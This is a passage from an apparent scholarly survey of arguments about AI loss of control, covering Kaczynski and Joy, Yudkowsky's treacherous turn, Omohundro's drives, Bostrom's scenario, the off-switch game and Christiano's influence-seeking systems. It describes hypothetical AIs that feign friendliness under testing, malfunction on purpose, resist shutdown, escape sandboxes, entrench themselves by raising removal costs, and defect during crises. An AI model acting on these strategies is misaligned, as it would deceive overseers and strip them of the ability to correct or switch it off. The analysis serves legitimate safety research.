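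Most readers in the technology industry came across the passage in other people's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a largely optimistic book about intelligent computers. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read part of the book before publication and quoted the passage in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy wrote that readers of Kurzweil's book learn that Kaczynski wrote the passage only when they turn the page, and he began handing the book to friends to watch them find out. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and said he could easily have been the next target, but he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

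As Joy reproduces it, the reasoning starts from the assumption that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can. It then runs as follows:

1. Society and its problems become more complicated, while machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of their decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. In the end, the decisions needed to keep society running are too complicated for people to make sensibly, and the machines are in effective control.
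4. People cannot simply turn the machines off, because they depend on them so much that doing so "would amount to suicide".

Kaczynski expects people to "drift" into dependence on machines. He denies that people would choose to hand over power or that "the machines would willfully seize power". He also declines to guess what the machines would do once in control, so his argument does not require a misaligned AI and could apply even to machines that always serve people well.

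Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether the argument is sound. The second step is the strongest because, as Butler had argued in 1872, each handover suits the people who make it, and those who refuse fall behind. The third step is weaker because it assumes that the complexity will keep growing and that people have to live with it. A country that can no longer balance its electricity grid by hand might still build a simpler grid, or pay engineers to practise running part of it without the machines. People would accept worse results in return for keeping control. They may not do so in time, but the passage gives no reason to think that they can't.

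The word "suicide" in the last step also makes the choice look starker than it is, because "the machines" are not a single thing with a single switch. People could replace one system at a time, just as Forster's characters might have left their Machine while some could still live without it. The argument does succeed against relying on the off switch in an emergency, when there is no time for gradual replacement and people with no other way to feed a city will hesitate to switch off the system that feeds it.

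The argument also does not support the revolution Kaczynski wanted, which was meant to destroy industrial technology. Kurzweil objected in his book that humanity cannot go back to nature because there are now too many people and too little nature left. A similar point about giving up steam appears in Butler's treatise.

In the second half of the passage, which writers on AI quote less often, a small elite keeps control of the machines. This elite no longer needs anyone else's work and may decide to get rid of everybody else. The majority then depend on machines that the elite can switch off, much as the public does in Tegmark's story of the Omega Team.

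Joy himself worried more that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He proposed that people give up research in the most dangerous areas, which would at least happen before anyone depended on the results. When he took his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy found that Hillis already accepted the future that alarmed Joy. Hillis's reply offers no reassurance against the argument about drift, in which people lose the ability to turn back by getting used to gradual changes.

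Of these writers, Weizenbaum and Kaczynski describe entrenchment most fully, and both describe it as a dependence that nobody directs. Officials, managers and customers choose what works, and the machine stays on without having planned to. Writers in the 2020s returned to this kind of gradual loss of control. Turing and Wiener imagined machines that might outwit people, but did not suggest that such a machine would make itself needed in order to stay on. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" could have explained why a machine would do this, but nobody applied the phrase to a machine that people could no longer do without.

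## The treacherous turn: usefulness as a way to gain trust, 2001–2018

In June 2001, a year after Joy's essay, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that would hide its aims from the programmers who could still switch it off. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2014, Bostrom named this pattern the treacherous turn.

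### Yudkowsky's faulty AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to build an AI that would stay benevolent while it rewrote its own code. He rejected the idea of a captive machine waiting to rebel. He argued that selfishness is a product of human evolution and would not appear in a program by itself.

Yudkowsky worried instead about a fault that changed the goals of an AI already capable of human-like reasoning. Such an AI would probably realise that it was now at odds with its programmers. Its best plan would be to pretend to be friendly and hide the change until it became superintelligent. He also considered a bargain in which the AI causes no trouble and the programmers store it on disk until it can receive a citizen's rights.

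A footnote explains why an AI might refuse the bargain. Suppose it can have an equal share of the solar system, as one citizen among six billion, or try for all of it. Most people would take the certain share, but an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would try for everything if its chance of success were better than one in six billion.

His remedy was a "flight recorder". If the hardware is fully predictable and the programmers record every input with its exact timing, they can later reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. They can then search for the moment when the AI decided to hide something, even years later and with tools invented after it made its plan, instead of having to catch that decision as it happens.

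A full check by this method takes as much computing as the AI has used in its whole life. Programmers would also have to develop the inspection tools without the AI's help, which Yudkowsky expected them to find "extremely onerous". Programmers who had come to rely on the AI would be tempted to let it work on these tools, which could weaken the safeguard. Yudkowsky did not want to depend much on such controls anyway, writing that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

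In the same document, Yudkowsky responded to Joy's repeated statement that "we" must give up dangerous research. He replied that humanity does not act as one group, and that a ban would leave the research to the countries and groups that ignored it.

### Self-protection without malice

Yudkowsky's AI hides because something has gone wrong with it. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that even machines working exactly as their makers intended would have a reason to resist being turned off, because staying on helps with most goals. He argued that almost all such systems would also protect their goals from alteration. At the conference where he presented the idea, the previous speaker had discussed military robots and suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told the audience that even a chess robot would resist being turned off (Self-Aware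 Systems, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009).

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version on Omohundro's website, uses the same robot to answer a common reassurance to nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" The robot would try to prevent that. It could do so by hiding its intentions, though the argument doesn't specify a method. Omohundro recalled that some audience members stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

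Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects more calmly that a chess program searches only among chess positions, and that its goal has no meaning outside them. Giving it more computing power would therefore never lead it to consider its plug. This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it shows that Omohundro's example assumes more than it seems to, since his robot must already represent the room, the power supply and the people in it. But designers who want an AI to run a factory or manage a company have to give it a model of the world, and its own off switch is part of that world.

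*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argued that an AI may have other uses for the scarce resources people need. It might, for example, harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. To protect themselves, unsafe AIs might therefore "actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", since being destroyed would stop them from reaching their goals. The paper suggested that "a broad range of AI designs" might do this, whereas in 2001 it had been described as the response to a rare breakdown.

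In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan posted on Econlib Yudkowsky's list of what to expect from a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The list includes persuading the programmers that the AI is friendly, hiding its real thoughts from them, and giving no sign of misalignment until it is nearly certain of success.

The 2010 paper offers "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", and dismisses as science fiction the story of robots that come to resent their low status and rebel. This contrast with fiction is too broad, because Asimov's Machines and Colossus feel no resentment either and take control to carry out the tasks people gave them. The paper cites Joy and Omohundro, but not Butler, Turing, Wiener or any novel.

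Its remedy, like the flight recorder, is to look inside the machine. Nobody could tell by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it was searching for winning positions rather than losing ones. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search procedure themselves, whereas developers have no comparable way to read the aims of a language model.

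### Bostrom's story of a successful project

Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a project that ends in disaster although the evidence has been encouraging throughout:

1. People put early AI to work in trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. It mostly does well, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a drone fires at civilians.
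2. Some people call for regulation, others for smarter systems. The systems become smarter and have fewer accidents, so people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.
3. Large industries grow up around these systems, and governments come to see them as vital to the economy and defence. Prestigious scientists have built careers on them. Those who predicted disaster have been wrong again and again.
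4. Researchers build a more general AI and test it in a sandbox, a closed software environment. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. After the better part of a century of work towards this point, nobody is going to stop.
5. The researchers let it out.
6. Once it is strong enough, the AI strikes "without warning or provocation" and starts to reshape the world according to its own goals.

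The AI that turns does not appear until the fourth step, and before its release it only behaves well in tests. People do everything else, from drawing the general lesson and building the industries to funding the project and opening the sandbox. The safety gains in cars and drones are real, but they lead people to trust a different kind of system, one that can understand that it is being tested. Bostrom argues that greater intelligence makes a simple AI safer but a very capable one more dangerous, so a strategy that has always worked suddenly fails.

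The investment in the fourth step is mostly a sunk cost rather than a removal cost, because the money and the decades of work are gone whether or not the researchers continue. Bostrom still expects it to sway them, along with the excitement of being so close. Deleting the AI would not stop any hospital or power grid, because it is in a sandbox and serves nobody. People do use what the industries in the third step produce, but those industries rely on the older systems, not on the new AI.

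Two further cases show that the turn can happen even if the machine does not plot from the start or does not want to survive. In the first, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and making money, so it does these things well and keeps improving. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. It goes ahead once it is too strong for anyone to stop, and keeps the idea to itself until then. Its early helpfulness was a real attempt to reach the same goal.

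In the second, the AI accepts its own termination because it calculates that the programmers will replace it with a somewhat different system that will pursue a similar goal. It may even choose to malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way. The engineers who examine it then believe they have learned something valuable and place more trust in the next system. Switching this AI off works, but doesn't remove the danger. The AI has no use for entrenchment because it cares only about its goal, not about preserving the machine.

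In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview from September 2014, Bostrom explained why films would not prepare people for such an outcome (Bostrom, 2014). Stories need human heroes, mounting difficulties and an enemy with a fatal flaw, a limitation he calls "good-story bias". He thought it far more likely that nothing unusual would happen until everyone was suddenly dead.

### Trust and dependence

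Under the removal rule, people remove an AI when the harm they expect from keeping it exceeds the loss from removing it. The treacherous turn affects the first quantity and entrenchment affects the second. If people think an AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, for an expected harm of 50, and removing it would mean a loss of 20, they would remove it. A deceptive AI could avoid removal by convincing them that the chance is only 1%, which lowers the expected harm to 5. An entrenched AI could stay in place even if they still expected a harm of 50, because the loss from removing it had risen to 80.

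The difference matters most when people learn the truth. If they discover that Bostrom's AI is deceiving them while it is still weak, they switch it off and lose only 20. Learning that an entrenched AI is as dangerous as they feared changes nothing, because they already knew that and still cannot bring themselves to act. After the turn, Bostrom's AI no longer needs to be useful to anyone, while an entrenched AI is safe from being switched off only as long as people need it.

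Trust could lead to reliance, since people hand more work to a system they trust and may then forget how to do the work themselves. Paul Christiano's 2019 account of influence-seeking linked the two in this way, but in Bostrom's story the AI goes directly from testing in a sandbox to its strike, without a stage in which people come to rely on it.

Dependence is a minor theme in this literature. Armstrong (2013) warned in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* that even people who confine an AI to answering questions could fall into its traps, yield to its manipulation or end up "simply becoming dependent" on it.

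In the September 2014 interview, when asked about pulling the plug, Bostrom answered that people can find it hard to switch off even systems with no will and no ability to plan, such as the internet. He did not say why there, but in his 2015 TED talk he gave dependence as the reason. In the full transcript, Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he gives this reason in reply to an imagined listener who would "just shut it off" if an AI that had been told to make people smile began putting electrodes into their facial muscles.

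Bostrom gave dependence only one sentence in the talk and soon moved on to ways an AI might escape from a sealed computer. It might trick an employee, send radio signals by wiggling electrodes in its own circuits, or supply the design for a useful technology with a hidden side effect. He never suggested that an AI would deliberately make people dependent on it. In his account of the turn, people leave the AI on at first because they see no reason to switch it off, and later because they are unable to, rather than out of reluctance.

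### The off-switch game

Soon afterwards, the computer scientists Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues (2016) turned the problem of the off switch into a mathematical game in *The Off-Switch Game*. They begin by mentioning more than 150 years of debate about misbehaving AI, which goes back to about the time of Butler's letter, but the early writer they quote is Turing. They treat his passing remark about turning off the power as a plan for controlling machines and ask how hard it would be to carry out.

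A robot in the game is considering an action that is worth *u* to a human. The human knows what *u* is, while the robot has only a rough idea. The robot's purpose is to do whatever is best for the human, and it has three choices:

- It can act at once without asking, for example after disabling its off switch. On average this is worth E[*u*], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible.
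- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human allows the action when *u* is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(*u*, 0)],

while the better of the other two choices is worth

max(E[*u*], 0).

Waiting is always worth at least as much, because the human chooses after seeing *u*, while the robot would have to choose before seeing it. If the human stops it, the robot can infer that the action would have been bad and that being stopped was better.

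The result depends on the robot being unsure and the human being competent. These invented numbers show how:

| What the robot believes about the action | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human never errs | Waiting, if the human errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% likely to be worth +10, otherwise −10 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Certain to be worth +10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

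A robot with no idea whether its plan is good should wait for a human's approval, even if the human is fallible. A confident robot should wait only if the human makes few mistakes, and one that is certain gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

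They also derive a formula for the case in which the robot's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Let π(*u*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *u*, let π′ be how steeply that probability rises as *u* increases, and let *K* be the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage of waiting is then

*σ*² × E[π′] − |*μ*| × *K*.

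The first term grows when the robot is less certain and when the human's decisions follow the real value of the action more closely. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning. If the robot cannot distinguish the human's decisions from random triggering, it has no reason to keep the switch.

Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. The paper shows that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. It also acknowledges that the robot in the game can learn about *u* only from the human's decision. With another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and any kind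 of human irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

None of this would restrain a treacherous AI. The robot defers because it wants what the human wants and thinks the human knows better what that is. A paperclip maximiser already knows what it wants, so all it would learn from a human's decision to switch it off is that it will make fewer paperclips. The game is a proposal for how to build an AI, and it leaves open whether anyone can build one whose purpose really is to serve people.

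### When using the switch is expensive

In the original game, pressing the switch costs the human nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that one could charge the robot for disabling its switch, but they do not charge the human for using it. The following extension, which is not theirs, adds a removal cost *c*. Switching the robot off is now worth −*c* instead of 0, so the human does it only when the action would be even worse than that. Waiting is worth

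E[max(*u*, −*c*)].

Suppose again that the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. If *c* is 0, the human stops the bad action and waiting is worth 5. If *c* is 4, the human still stops it but loses 4 by doing so, and waiting is worth 3. If *c* is 15, the human accepts a loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 15, so nobody uses the switch and waiting is worth 0, the same as acting without asking. People then suffer the bad action half the time, even if the robot is perfectly obedient and the switch works.

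The robot in the game would also be worse off, because its purpose is to do well for the human. It therefore has a reason to keep *c* low, for instance by helping people to maintain a backup. A misaligned AI that simply benefits from running has the opposite incentive. When *c* is 0, people switch it off half the time, and when *c* is 15, they never do. By raising *c* to 15, it gains as much as it would by disabling the switch, while leaving the switch visibly in place. This is the simplest argument that an AI would deliberately entrench itself, and nobody working on the treacherous turn in these years made it.

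### What a good test result is worth

Bostrom calls behaving well under test "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike", so passing a test doesn't show whether an AI is friendly. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher treats the treacherous turn as Bostrom's answer to the obvious objection that developers could test an AI in a safe environment before releasing it, as they do with self-driving cars. Danaher compares the AI to a pool player who loses a few games on purpose and waits for a large bet before showing how well he can play.

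Danaher accepts that an AI could behave like this but thinks the idea has "profound epistemic costs". If the idea is right, no amount of evidence could rule out a future turn, and someone may even have already built a dangerous AI that is hiding its powers. He supposes that Bostrom, who likes to reason in probabilities, would say that a great deal of reassuring evidence should make people much less worried. But he finds no such qualification in the chapter and is unsure whether Bostrom accepts the costs.

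Whether the reply he imagines would work depends on how well dangerous AIs can pretend to be safe. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that an AI is dangerous, and that safe AIs always pass the test. If one dangerous AI in ten would pass, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2.4%. If every dangerous AI would pass, the chance stays at 20%, however many times the test is repeated. So good results should reassure people only if a dangerous AI would be too clumsy to show the testers what they want to see.

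That makes the idea hard to refute by watching an AI behave. This is a fair complaint against anyone who cites good behaviour as a sign of treachery, but not against Bostrom, who claims that the behaviour is no evidence either way. People can still learn from other sources. Yudkowsky's flight recorder would let them look for a decision to deceive, and knowing how developers trained an AI could change their initial 20% estimate.

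### Would a flawed AI give itself away?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel knew this line of thought from its beginning. His praise appears at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, which he called the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. In *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book and two other works, Goertzel (2015) interprets the book as an argument for regulating advanced AI heavily and perhaps leaving it to a few government-approved researchers.

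A year later, in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel proposed that an AI will probably adopt human values sincerely if people teach it those values through shared experience while its intelligence is growing towards the human level. In a passage quoted in Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, he argued against the turn on the grounds that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because "a web of lies" is complicated to keep up. On this view, a flawed AI would make visible mistakes long before it was dangerous, which others have called the "sordid stumble".

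The argument is somewhat persuasive for an AI that must deceive its makers for years. It would have to remember what it had told each of them and keep every action consistent with the story, and one slip might expose the deception. In Danaher's terms, Goertzel argues that few dangerous AIs would pass the test, so passing is good evidence that an AI is safe.

Alignment Forum suggests a reason for doubt. Many tasks reward an AI for being more capable, but few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has, so its abilities may grow while its goals remain wrong. Faking shared values also may not take much extra effort. An AI that works for people has to learn what they approve of anyway, and it can use that knowledge whether or not it shares their values. The AI that wants to make its sponsor happy has nothing to fake for most of its life, and would have to hide only one idea until it was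 strong enough to act on it.

Before 2018, nobody had an AI system capable enough to settle how often real systems would deceive, so researchers used small examples. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* lists a toy model that Armstrong posted in January 2016 and a small simulated world that Michaël Trazzi released in July 2018. Such models can make the idea precise, but they cannot show how likely a treacherous turn is. Tests on working language models came only in the 2020s.

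Even if Goertzel is right that a flawed AI would stumble first, people would still have to understand what the stumble meant. The accidents in Bostrom's story are stumbles too, and people respond by making the systems smarter. Developers who catch an AI in a clumsy lie may correct it, but the result could be either an honest AI or a better liar, and both would do well on the next test.

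## Influence-seeking systems: Christiano, Russell and Ngo, 2019–2020

On 17 March 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, posted a short essay called *What failure looks like* on LessWrong. He thought disaster was more likely to come from many AI systems already in use than from a single AI that deceives the project that built it, as Bostrom had described. The essay describes what could happen if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want, and if progress is slow enough for AI to spread through the economy first. If progress were very fast, Christiano expected the same problems to arise inside one laboratory, which would be closer to Bostrom's story.

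Part I of the essay, "You get what you measure", concerns goals that are easy to measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and trial and error favours the easier goal. An AI trained to reduce complaints about the police might eventually do so by suppressing them. People would grow richer for a while and disagree about whether anything was wrong, but human reasoning would gradually lose its power to steer society. Part II describes systems that seek influence and could turn this slow decline into a sudden breakdown.

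### How training could favour influence-seeking

"Influence-seeking" is Christiano's term for behaviour that seeks to gain and expand influence, whatever the final goal. His familiar examples include corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He argues in four steps that training could produce AI systems of the same kind:

1. Training tries out a huge number of policies, which are ways of choosing what to do, and keeps the ones that score well. As AI improves, some policies will understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach a goal.
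2. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, because doing the task well is a good way to gain influence.
3. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that wants influence.
4. People can suppress such systems only while they understand something the systems don't. Once AI can outthink its overseers, people have to automate the checks, and the automated checkers may come to seek influence too.

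The second step explains why training would fail to remove influence-seekers, but not why any would appear. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how common they would be. Many different goals could lead an AI to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target, so training might find influence-seekers more often. But training changes successful policies gradually, and a policy might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. If it still understood its goal imperfectly when it became that clever, seeking influence slightly more could raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

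A small calculation, which is not in the essay, shows how much depends on the checks. Suppose that people regularly test their AI systems and replace those that fail with copies of those that pass. If a fraction *a* of the influence-seekers pass and a fraction *b* of the others do, then after *n* rounds the ratio of influence-seekers to other systems is

starting ratio × (*a*/*b*)ⁿ.

In a hypothetical example, one system in 100 seeks influence at the start. If 90% of the influence-seekers pass each round of testing because they study the test, and 80% of the others pass, influence-seekers make up more than half of all systems after 40 rounds. If the test works and only 40% of influence-seekers pass each round, they fall to about one in 100,000 after ten rounds. Christiano expects the first outcome once influence-seekers can outthink the people or programs testing them.

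One reader doubted that having a goal would lead an AI to seek influence, and pointed to a program that collected power-ups in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Finishing would have made a better impression on its developers, who could switch it off. Christiano replied that he worried less about an AI working out that influence would serve its goal than about selection producing influence-seeking. His argument therefore differs from that of Omohundro, who started with an agent that already has a goal and asked what it would plan to do.

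Selection can also happen outside a computer. Christiano says the concern would be the same if engineers built a better automated company by trial and error, or if the reasoning were spread across a whole economy. Butler's steam engines also spread because people kept the machines that served them, but the engines had no aims. Christiano's process could select systems that do have aims, and that serve people well only until the systems would gain more by stopping.

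### From good service to a correlated failure

At first, influence-seeking systems gain influence mostly by "making themselves useful and looking as innocuous as possible". They may sell services to earn money for themselves and their owners, give sensible policy advice so that officials consult them more often, or help people feel happy.

Christiano imagines systems occasionally misbehaving in the open, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resists being decommissioned. By this time people broadly understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and protecting themselves would be expensive. If they deal well with the small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more. This is entrenchment in the ordinary sense, because people keep the systems when they know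 that removing them would be expensive and can only guess at the danger of leaving them in place.

Eventually society reaches a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together and people cannot use one to replace another. Correlation makes such a failure far more likely. If ten systems each failed independently on 1% of days, all ten would fail on the same day about once in 10²⁰ days. If they shared a weakness that a single event could trigger, all ten might fail on one day in 100.

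After this point, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling what remains after a catastrophe than from staying on good terms with existing institutions. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, and the disturbance pushes others into conditions unlike those of their training, so they fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. At first this might look like any other breakdown of a complicated society, or like a conflict in which many people sympathise with the AI systems. But the influence-seeking systems are still there afterwards, and people are probably unable to get rid of them.

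He also describes a version without any visible catastrophe. As armies, police forces and government offices become more automated, leaders rely on complicated systems to carry out their decisions. One day a military leader gives an order and finds that it has no effect. The government may panic and order a strong response, but that order has to pass through the same systems. The leaders keep their legal authority, and nobody has threatened or physically stopped them, but they depend on AI to carry out any decision, including a decision to remove the AI.

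### When it pays to stop cooperating

In Bostrom's story, an AI turns when it has become strong enough. In Christiano's, it may turn because people have become less able to cope without automation, even if the AI itself has not changed. Let *V* be the influence a system expects if it goes on behaving well, *W* the influence it expects after a successful defection, and *r* the chance that people recover and remove it, which would leave it with nothing. Defection pays when

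(1 − *r*) × *W* > *V*.

In an invented example, *V* is 30 and *W* is 100. If people's chance of recovering, *r*, is 90%, defection is worth only 10, so the system keeps working. If they close their backup services and *r* falls to 50%, defection is worth 50. A war or a cyberattack lowers *r* for a while, so a crisis would be a natural moment to defect.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned this part of the essay in the comments. He expected the most influential systems to police one another and strengthen the safeguards, because they have the most to lose in a catastrophe. In the terms above, *V* rises as a system succeeds. With *V* at 60, defecting would be the better choice only if the chance of recovery were below 40%. Ngo compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once, which society might not survive but which is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate.

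Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, replied that influence-seeking systems might expect people to take their influence back eventually, which would lower *V*. He added that such failures can happen without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. Ngo was mostly questioning whether things would go wrong in this way. His objection applies less to the early stages of the cascade, because systems can break down together without agreeing on anything.

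### Entrenchment or exploitation

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano writes that "none of the concerns in this post are novel", though he does not say who raised them before. Kaczynski and Weizenbaum had described societies that could not do without their machines, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described machines that behave well until they are strong. Christiano connected these ideas by suggesting that society's reliance on many useful systems determines when those systems would benefit from no longer being useful. One reader, reviewing the post, called Part II the classic treacherous turn, but "piecemeal across Society in different systems".

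Christiano's essay comes closer to deliberate entrenchment than earlier work on the treacherous turn, but it mostly describes AI systems that exploit people's dependence. These systems make themselves useful on purpose, but they do it to gain money and authority, and would have reason to even if people could easily replace them. People become dependent by automating one institution after another. When Christiano writes that influence-seeking patterns "become entrenched", he seems to mean that nobody can detect and remove them, rather than that people would miss their services.

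An influence-seeking system could try to bring the point of no recovery closer, for example by discouraging people from keeping manual backups. Christiano does not suggest this, and a system has less reason to do it when there are many others. Society's dependence on automation benefits all of them, so if a thousand systems share the advantage equally, the one that does the work gets a thousandth of it. Each system has a stronger reason to make people depend on it in particular, because this also protects it from competitors.

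Once the systems defect, people have already lost their services and would gladly switch them off. Dependence still protects the systems, because people also have to find food and restore electricity without the machines they used to rely on, and may be too weak and disorganised to succeed. A society could prepare by reducing its reliance beforehand, but Christiano says this would take an explicit, large-scale effort that might be very expensive.

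### Disputes over the essay

Some early readers thought the essay described a peaceful disaster. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording had misled the news site Vox, which took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Shulman pointed out that systems seeking power could also end up controlling robot armies. Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. But he expected people to lose before robots could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for things to go wrong than a clean war. He also said that although the essay described failure, he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

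Ngo (2021), in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, also misunderstood Part I. He took it to be about narrow tools that do not plan, and doubted that such tools could suppress evidence of their own failures or overcome human opposition. Christiano replied that he had not meant to draw any such distinction, and that the systems in Part I may understand the world well. Humans are the ones who rely on trial and error, because people who don't understand how an AI works can choose between systems only by measuring results. He said that people get what they measure in Part I and fail to get even that in Part II, and that he expected reality to be a mixture. Ngo then withdrew his endorsement of that part of his post.

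Ngo and Christiano continued to disagree about whether people would notice a problem in time. Ngo distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use in training from slower, more laborious checks of whether a deployed system is doing a good job. He thought an AI that had never trained on those checks would have no particular reason to game them, so people could use them to decide when to stop using it. Christiano expected the difference to be small, because developers would look for training methods that also did well on the slower checks. Checking helps most if people keep some measures out of the selection process altogether, which is difficult when a better result on any measure is worth money.

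Another commenter asked why people could not replace the systems in Part I with better ones, and suggested that the systems might prevent this. Christiano answered that people might keep failing to solve the problem as change accelerated, and might be unable to replace the systems by the time they tried. He acknowledged that he should have said more about what happens after AI has transformed the world. He had left it out because he thought all the important decisions would have been made by then.

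*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) answers the same question more fully, with five reasons why people might get stuck with the systems in Part I. Competition rewards those who use the systems, their owners lobby against regulation, and rising statistics make it unclear whether anything is wrong. People also come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them, and the systems may resist. The AI researcher Rohin Shah commented that dependence and resistance captured his reasons for expecting people to get stuck.

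To illustrate dependence, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but they would probably not give up electricity. AI could be even harder to give up. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, universities would close their medical and law schools to save money, and nobody would have the training to replace them. Clarke's historical example is farming, which may have made people's lives worse for thousands of years. Farming communities grew too large to live by hunting and gathering, and they forgot some of the necessary skills. Butler had made much the same argument about steam.

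Neither example shows that people would be stuck with a harmful AI, because a society that needs electricity can still replace a dangerous power station. People who depend on AI doctors could likewise install better ones, if they knew how to build them and the existing systems did not interfere. The argument for entrenchment therefore depends largely on Clarke's point about resistance. An AI with a goal such as raising people's reported sense of security would have reason to oppose its removal, which would probably lower the reported figures at first. A narrow system might only offer better protection to people who drop their complaints. A more general one could divide the opposition's attention, cut funding for research into better AI, or weaken the influence of its leading critics, as Asimov's Machines do.

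Clarke offers the colonisation of New Zealand as a parallel to Part I, but it fits Part II at least as well. Most early contact was peaceful, and trade with the British made the Māori better off. Tribes needed guns because their rivals had them, and those without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought the Māori. Useful trade had given them a foothold, and their incentives changed as they became stronger, so they did not need a plan from the start to behave this way.

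The most persistent complaint about Part II is that it is vague. A later commenter returned to the essay for examples of influence-seeking AI, but it did not say whether the systems must control armies or basic infrastructure, or how closely they must cooperate, before people are unable to recover, so the commenter lowered their confidence in the scenario. Christiano had written that any precise vision of catastrophe would be very unlikely to come true, which is a fair defence of leaving out details. But without some account of which services matter, nobody can tell how close a society is to being unable to recover. In 2021 he wrote a more concrete story.

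### Russell on off switches and lost skills

Later in 2019, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, brought the argument about self-preservation to a wider public in *Human Compatible*. Russell (2019) takes up Turing's remark about turning off the power at strategic moments and replies that this may be impossible, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro had made the same argument with a chess robot. Russell adds that this argument makes Asimov's Third Law, which tells robots to protect themselves, unnecessary.

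His examples all involve barriers, violence or copies. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills four of the five astronauts aboard its ship to stop them interfering with its mission. In the film *Transcendence*, a scientist's uploaded mind copies itself onto millions of computers so that nobody can switch it off. Neither machine protects itself by making people depend on it.

Russell also writes that the mathematician I. J. Good worried about losing control of machines "like Butler, Turing, and Wiener before him". This is true, but it groups very different fears together. Good imagined a machine that designs ever better machines and leaves human intelligence far behind, while Butler's treatise is about dependence on engines.

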